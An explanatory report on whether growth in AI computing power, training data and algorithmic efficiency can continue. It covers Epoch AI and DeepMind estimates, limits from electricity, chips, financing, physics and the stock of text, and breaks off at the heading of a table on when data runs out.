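# Limits to growth in computing, data and algorithms, and how much human work AI could replace

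## The three inputs and the argument built on them

Modern artificial intelligence (AI) systems, such as the language models behind ChatGPT and Claude, learn tasks like translating a sentence or finding a bug from examples, without anyone writing out the rules. Programmers set up a network with a very large number of adjustable values, and a training procedure gradually changes those values until the network's output comes close to the examples. The three inputs to this process are computing power, training data and algorithms. All three have grown exponentially for a decade or more, and over the same period AI systems have gone from labelling photographs to writing software and proving theorems.

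Many people in the field conclude from this record that if the inputs keep growing, AI will come to do most or all of the work humans now do. Others expect growth to stall well before that because chips, electricity, money, text or good ideas will run short.

### Compute, data and algorithms

Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run an AI system. Researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single sum or multiplication. The Perceptron Mark I of 1957, the first artificial neural network, learned to tell whether a card was marked on the left or the right, and training it took about 700,000 operations. Henshall's *4 Charts That Show Why AI Progress Is Unlikely to Slow Down* (TIME, 2023) compares that with an estimated 21 septillion (2.1 × 10²⁵) for GPT-4, which OpenAI released 66 years later. That is about 65 doublings, or roughly one a year.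 Growth has been faster recently. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the compute used to train the leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, which is more than two doublings a year. The largest training run that Epoch AI lists is that of xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

Data is the material a model learns from. Most of it is text, but it also includes images, recordings and computer code. A growing share is synthetic, meaning that it comes from AI systems or simulations instead of people. Henshall uses the phrase "home run" to show why more data helps. More text contains more sentences in which "run" follows "home", whether about baseball or some emphatic success, so a model trained on it better predicts when "run" is the likely next word. The Perceptron was trained on six data points. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues,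 2026), a Google DeepMind report on how AI might develop beyond human level, cites text collections of up to three trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the growth of training datasets at about 2.5-fold a year.

Algorithms here are the methods that turn compute and data into a trained model: the layout of the network, the rule for adjusting it and the way of choosing examples. Better algorithms let developers reach a fixed level of ability with less compute, a gain known as higher algorithmic efficiency. A common benchmark is AlexNet, a program that in 2012 set a new standard for recognising objects in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the compute needed to match AlexNet's score has since fallen about threefold a year, which over ten years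 would be a factor of 59,000. More recently, according to Bengio and colleagues, OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than the earlier GPT-4.5, yet GPT-5 does better on a range of tests, including one of PhD-level science questions.

Compute and data also depend on each other. Training compute is proportional to the size of the model times the number of tokens, and the most efficient way to use extra compute is to increase both at about the same rate. According to Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* (2023), data needs to grow only about half as fast as compute, which means that five times as much compute calls for about 2.2 times as much data (the square root of five). That is close to the 2.5-fold growth that Bengio and colleagues report.

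### How developers train and use a model

Developers first gather raw data and filter out duplicates and harmful content. In pretraining, the model then learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large corpus, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Developers track this stage by the pretraining loss, the model's average error in predicting text it has not seen. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026) treats pretraining as the stage that creates a model's abilities and the later stages as ways of drawing them out. It adds that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

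Reinforcement learning (RL) follows, in which the model attempts tasks and the training procedure adjusts it towards whatever scored well. Human raters supply some of the scores, and in mathematics and programming an automatic check can establish whether the answer is right. This stage used to take less compute than pretraining, but Genewein and colleagues write that over the past year the later parts of training, often with synthetic RL tasks, have started to match and overtake it. RL can also raise ability a great deal while pretraining loss stays the same, as Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, said in December 2026, according to *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* on the Chinese technology news site IT之家. This is a reason to doubt that pretraining loss alone can track progress.

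The last stage is use, which engineers call inference. Each answer uses compute, and since September 2024 developers have offered "reasoning" models, which produce many intermediate steps before they answer. Extra compute at this stage improves the answers of an already trained model, so a figure for "training compute" covers only part of what goes into a system's performance.

### What the growth rates multiply to

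A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor over equal periods of time. If the factor is *g* per year, then after *t* years the quantity is *g*ᵗ times its starting value, and it doubles every log 2 / log *g* years. Fivefold growth a year means a doubling every 5.2 months. Even growth of 1.5 times a year, which doubles a quantity about every 20 months, amounts to 7.6-fold growth over five years. When several exponentially growing quantities are multiplied together, their yearly factors multiply, and their doublings over any given period add.

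Genewein and colleagues combine three estimates into a single growth rate. Each year, they estimate, a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much compute because chips improve. Spending on chips grows about 2.5-fold. Algorithms improve about threefold, which has the same effect as owning three times as many chips. Effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, therefore grows 1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25-fold a year. They round this down to ten and call the result conservative, but warn that errors in the three factors compound.

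The calculation leaves out data. Two of its factors (price and spending) concern compute and one concerns algorithms, so their product describes progress only if the supply of suitable data grows fast enough.

Growth of 11.25-fold a year compounds to a factor of about 180,000 over five years. Hardware contributes 2.9 doublings, spending 6.6 and algorithms 7.9. The world's chips could then run something like 180,000 copies of a given model for every copy they can run today. At the rounded rate of tenfold a year, the factor over a decade is ten billion, or more than one copy per person on Earth for each copy today.

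Much of that growth comes from rising spending. Spending that grows 2.5-fold a year is 98 times higher after five years. Capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year, according to Epoch AI, and $98 trillion would be most of the world's annual output. Spending cannot plausibly keep growing that fast for the full five years, so it matters how much growth would remain without the spending increase.

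The table below changes one factor at a time, using alternative values based on published estimates. Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (November 2026), and Bengio and colleagues give a range of two- to sixfold for algorithms.

| What changes | Growth per year | Doubling time | Growth over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
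| Nothing (1.5 × 2.5 × 3) | 11.25× | 3.4 months | 180,000× |
| Spending stops growing | 4.5× | 5.5 months | 1,800× |
| Spending grows 4× | 18× | 2.9 months | 1.9 million× |
| Algorithms stop improving | 3.75× | 6.3 months | 740× |
| Algorithms improve 2× | 7.5× | 4.1 months | 24,000× |
| Algorithms improve 6× | 22.5× | 2.7 months | 5.8 million× |

The doubling times differ by a factor of about two, but the five-year totals differ by a factor of several thousand, because each total is the yearly growth factor raised to the fifth power. Even rounding the yearly factor therefore matters. Epoch AI gives the ImageNet finding as a halving of the compute needed roughly every nine months, or a 2.5-fold improvement a year, while Genewein and colleagues cite the same research for threefold. Using 2.5 instead of 3 lowers the five-year total by 60%.

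The growth rate also depends on whose compute one counts. In the DeepMind calculation, 2.5 is the growth in spending. Epoch AI reports the same growth rate for the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter, which already includes the gains from better chips. For the world as a whole, effective compute may therefore be growing closer to 7.5-fold a year than 11-fold. The leading companies have outpaced the world by taking a larger share of its chips, which they can do only until they hold most of them.

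Even the low rows of the table contain very large numbers. Genewein and colleagues work through the case in which spending stops growing, cautiously assuming that costs fall fourfold each year. Work that needs $1 billion of compute today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. This projection depends only on today's abilities becoming cheap, so it seems much safer than any claim about what future models will be able to do.

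### The argument

The reasoning from growing inputs to the replacement of human work goes like this:

1. Compute, data and algorithmic efficiency are growing exponentially.
2. The ability of AI systems rises as these inputs grow.
3. Nothing will stop the inputs from growing soon.
4. Therefore AI will come to do most or all human work.

Henshall's August 2023 article presented the first three steps to a wide audience. It charted each input and relied on Jaime Sevilla, the director of Epoch AI, who expected companies to keep spending more until extra compute brought only slight improvements. The article concluded that progress would stay rapid for "at least the next few years", but did not claim that AI would take over human work. Its forecast has held up for compute, which Epoch AI still finds growing fivefold a year three years later.

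Epoch AI's own framework, from the same year, did take the fourth step. In this framework, AI's main effect is to automate labour, compute is the most important driver, and there is a 47% chance that transformative AI (roughly, AI that sets off a dramatic acceleration of economic growth) will arrive before 2043. Recent assessments are more cautious. Genewein and colleagues think that acceleration over the next years "cannot be ruled out". Bengio and colleagues present four Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) scenarios for 2030, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates, and treat all four as plausible.

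One reason for the caution is that the conclusion needs more than the three premises provide. They state that ability rises with the inputs, but not by how much. Genewein and colleagues describe two extremes. If each equal gain in ability requires multiplying effective compute by the same factor, exponential growth in the inputs yields only linear progress. If ability grows in proportion to effective compute, it grows exponentially too. Ability could also level off below what some jobs demand. Whether a capable system actually does a job then depends on employers, regulators and, for much work, the physical world. Epoch AI's framework makes its case mainly for work on information, and notes that nearly 40% of jobs in the United States can be done entirely remotely. Its case for robots is much less certain, since skills learned in simulation may transfer poorly to reality.

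The premise that the inputs grow exponentially describes a trend among the largest training runs, not every new model. GPT-5 is an exception. Epoch AI attributes this to competition, which left OpenAI short of time for the extensive testing needed to scale up the later stages of training on a bigger model. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 are also exceptions. IT之家 reports that they took under 10²⁶ FLOP to train, less than a fifth of the estimate for Grok 4. The Associated Press reported in November 2026 that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had examined Anthropic's internal data and found the company's models improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, at least on well-specified tasks. METR confidently ruled out growth in training compute as the cause.

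This is encouraging for people who expect growth to continue, because ability rose quickly without more compute, the input most exposed to physical limits. But it also makes it harder to predict future ability from a chart of compute, which is how the argument first became popular.

### Three meanings of "unbounded"

Disputes about whether AI progress is "unbounded" often go wrong because people use the word for three different claims.

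Hardly anyone who works on the question defends the most sweeping claim, that there is no limit even in principle. Genewein and colleagues take the possibility of superintelligence seriously, but still hold that physics and the mathematics of computation would constrain it. For some classes of problem, for instance, adding any amount of compute to a brute-force search barely helps.

A second claim is that AI will meet *no limit before it can do all human work*. Under this claim, growth may stop, even abruptly, as long as it stops above the level that human work requires. Genewein and colleagues think AI is unlikely to level off at or near human intelligence, at least if one counts large groups of AI systems working together, because developers can copy a system exactly, run it faster and pool what the copies learn. They leave open whether scaling can last long enough. They also set a fairly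 low bar for artificial general intelligence (AGI), defining it as a system that performs at the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks. The claim about all human work requires a stricter form of AGI that can perform every task humans can, including expert and manual tasks.

The most modest claim, and the easiest to test, is that the inputs will keep growing at today's rate for a stated number of years. Bengio and colleagues judge this technically feasible until around 2030. The number of years has to be explicit because it greatly changes the estimate. They write in one place that training compute could grow 125-fold by 2030, and in another that it could be roughly 3,000 times today's. Both figures follow from fivefold annual growth, but the smaller covers three years and the larger covers five.

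Some of these claims could be true while others are false. Spending on chips could flatten next year, which would end growth at today's rate. But if better chips and algorithms still increased effective compute fourfold a year, the DeepMind report's cautious estimate, it would grow about a millionfold in a decade, which might be enough for AI to do every human task. The inputs could also grow as projected until 2030 while AI remained far from doing every human task. In the OECD's stalled scenario, AI systems in 2030 quickly finish tasks that take people hours, but they remain unreliable and need people to prompt them, supply context and check the results.

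## Computing power: what its growth rests on and what limits it

A developer who wants more computing power needs chips, data centers, electricity and financing. The supply of each can grow only so fast, and the slowest to grow limits how fast computing power can grow.

### Where the growth comes from

The compute used in a training run equals the number of chips, times the operations each chip performs per second, times the length of the run. The chips are mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), which do many small calculations in parallel. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a September 2025 report commissioned by Google DeepMind, attributes most of the growth since 2018 to developers running more chips at once. Longer runs contributed less, and faster chips contributed the least.

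Longer training runs have probably contributed most of what they can to the growth in training compute. The electric power used by the leading runs has grown 2.1-fold a year and their energy use about threefold, so the runs must have lengthened about 1.4-fold a year. But a developer who trains one model for many months risks losing to a rival who starts later with better chips and methods, and according to recent reports the leading runs have held steady at about two months. If runs stop lengthening, compute growth of fivefold a year would drop to about 3.5-fold unless developers add chips faster.

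The growth of computing power in data centres can similarly be split into more hardware and better hardware. Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, which draws on satellite images and permits, finds that the record for computing power at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, while the record for electric power has doubled every ten months. Computing power has grown faster because the computing that chips do per watt has increased about 1.4-fold a year.

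| What is growing | Per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Compute of the leading training runs (since 2020) | 5× | 5 months |
| Computing power of the largest single site (since 2024) | 3.3× | 7 months |
| Computing power of all AI chips in the world (since 2022) | 3.3× | 7 months |
| Computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter (since 2024) | 2.5× | 9 months |
| Electric power of the largest single site (since 2024) | 2.3× | 10 months |
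| Computing power per dollar | 1.3× to 1.4× | 25 to 32 months |

The row for chips sold each quarter probably matters most in the long run, because training can only use chips that have been made. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that growth in these sales had slowed from roughly sixfold in 2023, when the success of ChatGPT set off a rush for Nvidia's H100 chip. There are hints of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, which had not yet shown up in the company's sales in the quarter that ended in July. The total stock of chips has grown faster, at 3.3-fold a year by an earlier Epoch AI estimate, but it still includes the surge of 2023 and cannot outgrow sales for long.

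Training runs are growing about twice as fast as the supply of chips, so each leading run needs a larger share of that supply. In 2025, a leading run used about 2.5% of the world's AI chips for as long as it lasted. If that share doubles every year, it will reach 26% in early 2029. Epoch AI's 2024 study of the limits to scaling took 26% as the most that the best-equipped company could put into one run. After that, runs could grow only as fast as the world's chip supply.

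The same limit applies to whole companies. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they started at 20% and quadrupled their compute each year while the world's total tripled, they would hold 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five.

The fivefold trend is well established up to 2025 but rather uncertain after that. Grok 4, from July 2025, is still the largest run on Epoch AI's list. Had the trend continued, someone would by now have done a run about ten times larger, but none is publicly known. Epoch AI acknowledges that it has limited data on closed models after early 2025. Developers may be keeping larger runs secret or using compute in other ways, as Anthropic apparently did with its smaller 2026 models.

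### Epoch AI's estimate for 2030

The most detailed attempt to work out when growth must stop is a 2024 study by Epoch AI of whether training compute could keep growing fourfold a year until 2030. It covers four limits: electric power, chip production, training data, and the delay in moving data between chips. For each limit, the researchers made a deliberately cautious estimate of how much would be available in 2030 and calculated the largest training run this would allow. They gave every input a range instead of a single value and sampled from those ranges many times. The simulation linked inputs that should move together so that, for example, a draw with heavy investment in chips tended to have heavy investment in power too.

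| Limit | Largest training run it would allow in 2030 (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Power at a single campus (1–5 gigawatts) | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across many sites (2–45 gigawatts) | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chip production | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Delay between chips | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Taking all four limits together, the study concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would be feasible by 2030. That is 10,000 times the compute used for GPT-4, roughly the same step as from GPT-2, which wrote rudimentary text in 2019, to GPT-4. The existing trend leads to almost exactly the same figure, since the largest runs of 2024 used about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and six years of fourfold annual growth multiply that by 4,096. Epoch AI therefore concluded that the four limits would not slow the trend until the end of the decade, with power the most likely to do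 so and chips next. The study did not address whether anyone would want to pay for such a run.

The 2 × 10²⁹ mark is 400 times Grok 4's training compute. Starting from mid-2025, fivefold yearly growth would reach it in early 2029, and fourfold growth in late 2029. The evidence from the more than two years since the study has different implications for each limit.

### Electric power

The study's estimate of the power needed starts from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained with 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP on 16,000 H100s. Each chip needs up to 1,700 watts, including cooling, networking and the rest of the building, so the cluster needed 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is 5,000 times larger. However, the researchers expected chips to become four times as efficient by 2030, less precise arithmetic to halve the power needed, and runs to last three times as long. Together, these changes reduce the power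 needed by a factor of 24, so it rises about 200-fold, to roughly 6 gigawatts. All data centres in the United States drew about 20 gigawatts on average at the time.

The assumption about the length of training runs now looks the weakest. Llama's run took 72 days, and if the leading runs stay near two months, the threefold saving in power from longer runs disappears and the 2030 run needs about 17 gigawatts. Epoch AI later estimated about 10 gigawatts by extending the trend in power instead.

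Supply has moved the other way. The study guessed that American AI data centres would have about 30 gigawatts in 2030 and that the largest company might have 10 of them. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI, the company expects a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027, and outside forecasters expect it and Anthropic to have five or six each by the end of 2026. If those plans hold, the largest company will have 10 gigawatts about three years earlier than the study guessed.

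Not all of this power can go into one run. The study assumed that a company would use 80% of its chips for training, but the 2025 report found that developers have been using 60–80% of their compute for inference. If 30% went to training, a company with 12 gigawatts could put less than 4 gigawatts into a run, well short of even the 6-gigawatt estimate. The power for a 2 × 10²⁹ run in 2030 seems attainable only if the recent pace of construction lasts beyond 2027 or companies use more of their capacity for training.

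The grid is a bigger obstacle to powering more AI chips than the price of electricity or the time it takes to build power plants. Epoch AI estimated that powering the chips would cost about 40% as much as the chips by 2030, even if AI developers had to pay for new gas plants. The United States added a net 250 gigawatts of gas capacity between 2000 and 2010, and builders can finish a gas or solar plant in under two years. But a new transmission line takes about ten years, new power plants have recently waited an average of five years for permission to connect, and a large transformer can take two years to arrive. These delays explain the interest in sites that generate their own power and in splitting one training run across several regions.

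### Chips and memory

An AI chip combines a processor with stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which supply data fast enough to keep the processor busy. Factories make the two separately, then join them in a step called advanced packaging. In 2024 Epoch AI expected processors to limit chip production less than packaging and memory, which were scarce. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the processors, needed only about 5% of the capacity of one of its most advanced production lines for that year's H100 chips. TSMC was more than doubling its packaging output within a year, and memory makers had sold nearly all their output until 2026.

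Later reports support that diagnosis. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* listed packaging and high-bandwidth memory as the bottlenecks of 2025, and a July note from the Federal Reserve (2026) describes high-bandwidth memory as a tightening limit as models grow. The Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix make about 70% of the world's ordinary memory chips and most of the high-bandwidth kind, so buyers have few other suppliers. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them, and the price of an hour on a GPU rose by about 30% in 2026.

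The number of chips, however, is ahead of schedule. A training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would need almost 20 million chips as powerful as the H100. If one company could get a fifth of the world's chips, the world would need about 100 million in total. Manufacturers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, roughly 13 million of them in that year. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the total will pass 100 million in the second half of 2027.

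So far, manufacturers have made more AI chips largely by taking factory capacity from other products. A harder limit will come once AI chips fill the most advanced factories, because output can then grow only as fast as companies build new ones. The 2024 study put the growth of advanced wafer production at 5–20% a year (a wafer is the silicon disc from which factories cut chips). With chips also getting about 1.4 times faster each year, computing power would grow 1.5- to 1.7-fold a year, far below today's rate.

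### The delay between chips

A large cluster also faces a limit that extra hardware cannot remove. To learn from a batch of text, the chips pass it through the model's layers one after another, then pass the corrections back in the opposite order. Many chips share the work on each layer and must exchange results before the next layer can start, and each exchange takes a minimum time. Developers can make up for this by putting more text into each batch, but beyond a certain size the extra text hardly improves the corrections. So a training run lasts at least as long as the number of batches multiplied by the minimum time per batch. Epoch AI's researchers call this limit the latency wall.

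The limit on the size of a training run can be estimated from the time each layer takes. Inside a server of eight chips, one step of calculation and data exchange takes about 14 millionths of a second. A layer needs eight such steps, or about 110 millionths of a second. At 20 tokens per parameter, a model with 700 trillion parameters (the adjustable values inside the network) should train on 1.4 × 10¹⁶ tokens. That makes about 230 million batches of 60 million tokens, the batch size people guess OpenAI used for GPT-4. Over nine months, each batch can take a tenth of a second, which is enough for some 850 layers. Such a run would use about 6 × 10³¹ FLOP.

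When chips have to exchange data between servers, the delay per layer rises to as much as 400 millionths of a second, and the ceiling on a training run drops to about 7 × 10³⁰ operations. After allowing for other uncertainties, Epoch AI put the ceiling between 3 × 10³⁰ and 10³², which is 15 to 500 times the size of the run it considers feasible by 2030. Engineers could also raise the ceiling by linking more chips directly or finding ways to use larger batches. Of the four limits, this seems the least pressing, at least before the 2030s.

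### Time to build

The 2024 study examined what would be possible in 2030 if companies started in time. A year later Epoch AI published an argument that they will not start in time, because larger projects take longer and investors want to see the results of one project before they pay for the next.

Every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year between the decision to build and the finished product, according to Epoch AI. Renting chips worth less than $30 million takes almost no time, and buying up to $1 billion worth takes about half a year. A data centre with $3 billion of compute takes one to two years. At $10–30 billion, the developer needs a very large site and a new power plant, which takes two to three years. At about $300 billion, the world needs new chip factories, which take four to five years each. Because nobody knows in advance whether a thousandfold increase will pay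 off, investors will prefer to increase compute tenfold, look at the returns and decide again. Growth therefore slows as each step takes longer. At the time of the analysis, OpenAI's compute was growing about 2.2-fold a year, a rate that would give it a trillion dollars' worth around 2030. With the delays included, Epoch AI moved the date to about 2035.

So far the delays have been smaller than this argument suggests. OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times its 2025 spending, so its growth has sped up. Meta's Hyperion site, then expected to be completed in late 2029 or 2030, was one of the article's examples of a slow project. According to Epoch AI's later data, it is expected to reach the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028. The largest sites now go from empty land to operation in under two years. Developers build them in phases, so they can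 train models and earn money before the last building is finished.

None of this refutes the argument about chip factories, since no company has yet reached the scale at which it needs a new one. Automation or political will might shorten the time it takes to build them. Still, a factory committed to in 2027 would add little before 2031, so companies and investors must decide very soon whether chip supply should keep multiplying into the early 2030s.

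### Money

The share of world output spent on AI helps show how long this investment can keep multiplying. AI investment is now about $1 trillion a year, or 0.83% of the world's output of about $120 trillion. If it grows 2.5-fold a year from that level starting at the end of 2026, as in the DeepMind calculation, and world output grows 5% a year in current prices, the share is multiplied by 2.5 / 1.05, or 2.38, each year. The share reaches *s* after log(*s* / 0.83%) / log 2.38 years.

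Spending passes 1% of world output in about March 2027 and 10% in the autumn of 2029, two years and ten months from the start. The last column shows a slower path of 1.7-fold growth a year, the rate at which the large cloud companies have recently been raising their capital spending.

| End of | Spending at 2.5× a year | Share of world output | Share at 1.7× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $1.0 trillion | 0.8% | 0.8% |
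| 2027 | $2.5 trillion | 2.0% | 1.3% |
| 2028 | $6.3 trillion | 4.7% | 2.2% |
| 2029 | $16 trillion | 11% | 3.5% |
| 2030 | $39 trillion | 27% | 5.7% |
| 2031 | $98 trillion | 64% | 9.3% |
| 2032 | $244 trillion | 152% | 15% |

Ten percent of world output is roughly what the world spends on health care. Halving the starting figure would delay every date on the fast path by only ten months. On the slower path, spending reaches 10% in early 2032. So growth near the recent rate must end within about six years, unless AI makes the economy grow much faster.

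People who expect spending to continue argue that employers pay about $60 trillion a year in wages and other compensation, so if AI could do much of that work, investing trillions to capture part of it would make sense. In one simplified economic model, where a large enough training run automates all work, the best level of AI investment quickly reaches double-digit percentages of world output. Epoch AI's own writers call a version of this result dubious, because real investors do not know what the returns will be.

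Evidence from 2026 suggests that lenders are still willing to fund growth in computing power. The five largest American cloud companies were on course to be spending more on capital by the third quarter than their operations bring in, so they need outside money. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examines nearly $50 billion of debt behind an expansion that Anthropic announced when its revenue was running below $9 billion a year. About $35 billion pays for chips and $15 billion for data centres. The chip designer Broadcom promised to cover most of the possible losses on $30 billion of the chip debt, and those lenders mostly accepted 5.75% interest. Others lent $4.5 billion at 8.5%, without that promise and with a weaker claim on the assets. Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit.

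That seems right for the next year or two, but the deals also show how much the lending depends on suppliers who vouch for their own customers. The technology news site The Information instead treats capital as the main bottleneck. It reports an estimate by Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, that a gigawatt of capacity can cost up to $50 billion. At that price, a cluster for the 2030 run would cost $300 billion at 6 gigawatts and $850 billion at 17.

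### What happens when spending stops multiplying

Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028* (2025) probably makes the strongest case for a long slowdown. He estimates that the cost of a leading training system grows 2.35-fold a year and its raw speed 3.55-fold. At those rates, a system would cost $140 billion in 2028, which he finds just about plausible, and $770 billion in 2030, which he thinks nobody will pay unless AI has become an enormous commercial success by then. Once budgets stop rising, compute would grow only as fast as chips get cheaper, about 1.4-fold a year. At that rate, repeating the roughly 2,000-fold speedup projected for 2022 to 2028 would take 22 years, until about 2050.

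One reply to his post estimates growth from chip supply instead. If chip output grows 1.3-fold a year and each chip improves 1.2-fold, compute grows 1.56-fold a year, and the same 2,000-fold increase would take 17 years. Part of the disagreement is about profit margins, since Nvidia could cut its prices when demand weakens. Nesov answers that removing the margins entirely would save at most 60% of the cost, equivalent to less than three years of growth. Both estimates point to a long period of slower growth, 3.7 times slower than now on Nesov's figures and 2.8 times slower on the reply's.

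But the slowdown would be gradual, because chips last for years and even constant purchases add to the stock. Suppose the amount of compute bought each year has been growing 2.5-fold annually, and then spending stays flat while the compute a dollar buys grows 1.3-fold a year. Ignoring old chips that wear out, the world's stock would still grow 1.8-fold in the first year, 1.6-fold in the second and about 1.4-fold in the fourth. Over the four years it would grow almost sixfold, compared with 39-fold on the old trend.

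### What physics leaves

Physics limits computing regardless of budgets or factory capacity. Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, showed in 1961 that erasing one bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat. Erasing turns two possible states into one, which reduces disorder in the memory. The second law of thermodynamics forbids a net loss of disorder, so the surroundings must gain at least as much, in the form of heat. The minimum is *kT* ln 2, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* the absolute temperature. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so one joule can erase at most about 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits. The limit applies only to operations that destroy information. In theory, a computer that never erases anything could release less heat, but nobody has built a useful one.

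Engineers have come a long way towards this limit. One useful computation took about 100 joules in the 1940s and takes trillionths of a joule on a modern AI chip, according to *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Efficiency doubled about every 1.6 years over that period. Today's logic gates still use between a thousand and a million times Landauer's minimum each time they switch, according to *Photons = Tokens* (2026). The same paper reports that AI hardware uses 10¹⁹ to 10²⁰ times the theoretical minimum energy to produce one token. Most of that gap exists because a model performs about a trillion operations per token, so closing it mainly requires better algorithms.

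Silicon chips will stop becoming more energy-efficient well before they reach Landauer's limit, because they also lose energy by switching transistors, charging and discharging wires, and leaking current. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) adds up these losses for an ideally efficient chip of the current type. Its central estimate, intended to be right to within a factor of ten, is 4.7 × 10¹⁵ simple four-bit operations per joule, about 200 times better than the processors of the time. Epoch AI's 2025 report draws on this work but uses a more cautious figure of at least 50 times. The efficiency of AI chips has been improving about 1.28-fold a year. At that pace, a 50-fold improvement would take about 16 years and a 200-fold improvement about 21.

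Total compute also depends on how much energy is available for it. In *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, Sharma (2026) multiplies the available power by 10¹² FLOP per joule, his estimate of what AI chips achieve in practice after accounting for cooling, idle time and data movement. Data centres of all kinds used only about 0.24% of the world's energy in 2024, so there is a lot of room to grow. But all of that energy ends up as heat. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air traps about 4 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface. The heat released directly by nuclear or fossil power plants would match that at about 2 × 10¹⁵ watts, a hundred times the world's present energy use.

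The table below uses Sharma's method to compare the computing power that three energy budgets could support with that of the world's AI chips at the end of 2025, about 2 × 10²² FLOP per second. It assumes that real chips can improve by the same factor of 200 as the theoretical limit.

| Power that goes to AI | Growth possible with today's chips | Growth possible at the silicon limit | Year reached at 2.5× a year |
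|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of today's world energy use (2 × 10¹² W) | 100× | 20,000× | 2036 |
| Heat equal to a doubling of carbon dioxide (2 × 10¹⁵ W) | 100,000× | 20 million× | 2044 |
| The entire output of the Sun (3.8 × 10²⁶ W) | 2 × 10¹⁶× | 4 × 10¹⁸× | 2072 |

Compute can grow by about four more factors of ten on a budget that people could plausibly supply, and by about seven before heat becomes a problem for the planet. Chips that got much closer to Landauer's limit than silicon can would add perhaps one to four more. At the present rate, compute would reach even the limit in the last row in only 47 years, and that limit assumes enclosing a star. Compute therefore cannot keep up its exponential growth for even a century, whatever people invent or spend, which rules out "unbounded" growth in the most sweeping sense.

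Whether computing power can keep growing at today's rate for a given number of years depends on money and factories, not physics. Based on the numbers above, the rate seems able to hold until about 2028 or 2029 and will probably fall soon after, unless AI has started to pay for itself on a huge scale.

The question these limits settle least is whether growth will stop before AI can do all human work, because nobody knows how much compute that would take. Sharma's rough estimate is that the human brain performs about 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, with a hundredfold range of uncertainty, and he warns that matching this number does not amount to reproducing a mind. By that estimate, silicon chips at their limit, running on a tenth of today's energy use, would supply the equivalent of about 40 billion brains, or five for every person alive. By the highest estimate for the brain, they would supply one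 for every two people.

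## Training data: how much is left and what can replace it

Even with enough chips, extra compute improves a model less and less unless the training text grows along with the model. The usual rule is about 20 tokens of text per parameter. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, so a run of *C* FLOP with *N* parameters and *D* tokens satisfies *C* = 6*ND*. Substituting *N* = *D*/20 gives *D* = √(20*C*/6). By this rule, a run the size of Grok 4's would need 41 trillion tokens if it consisted entirely of pretraining. The run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP that Epoch AI considered feasible by 2030 would need about 800 trillion.

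### How much text there is

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues forecast in *Will we run out of data?* (2022) that language models would use up high-quality text by 2024. Their 2024 revision moved the date to 2028.

The revised estimate starts from the part of the web that search engines index. Google's index holds about 250 billion pages, an average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about 4 bytes, which gives about 440 trillion tokens. Allowing for the uncertainty in each number raises the estimate to 510 trillion, with a range of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. Social media and private messages would bring the total to about 3,100 trillion.

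The researchers think developers can train on only 10–40% of web text, after removing duplicates, without making the model noticeably worse. But a model can train on the same text several times, which they estimate is equivalent to having up to five times as much text. They put the effective stock at about 300 trillion tokens and are 90% confident that it lies between 100 trillion and 1,000 trillion.

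The researchers assume that this stock grows by 0–10% a year, because the number of internet users rises by only 2–4% a year and old pages keep disappearing. The largest training datasets held around 10 trillion tokens in 2024 and had been growing 2.4-fold a year. If the stock grows 5% a year, the gap shrinks by a factor of 2.4 / 1.05 = 2.29 each year. Starting from mid-2024, a 30-fold gap would close in log 30 / log 2.29 = 4.1 years, in 2028. The table repeats the calculation across the researchers' ranges for the stock and for the growth of datasets.

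| Effective stock in 2024 | Datasets grow 3× a year | Datasets grow 2.4× a year | Datasets grow 1.9× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
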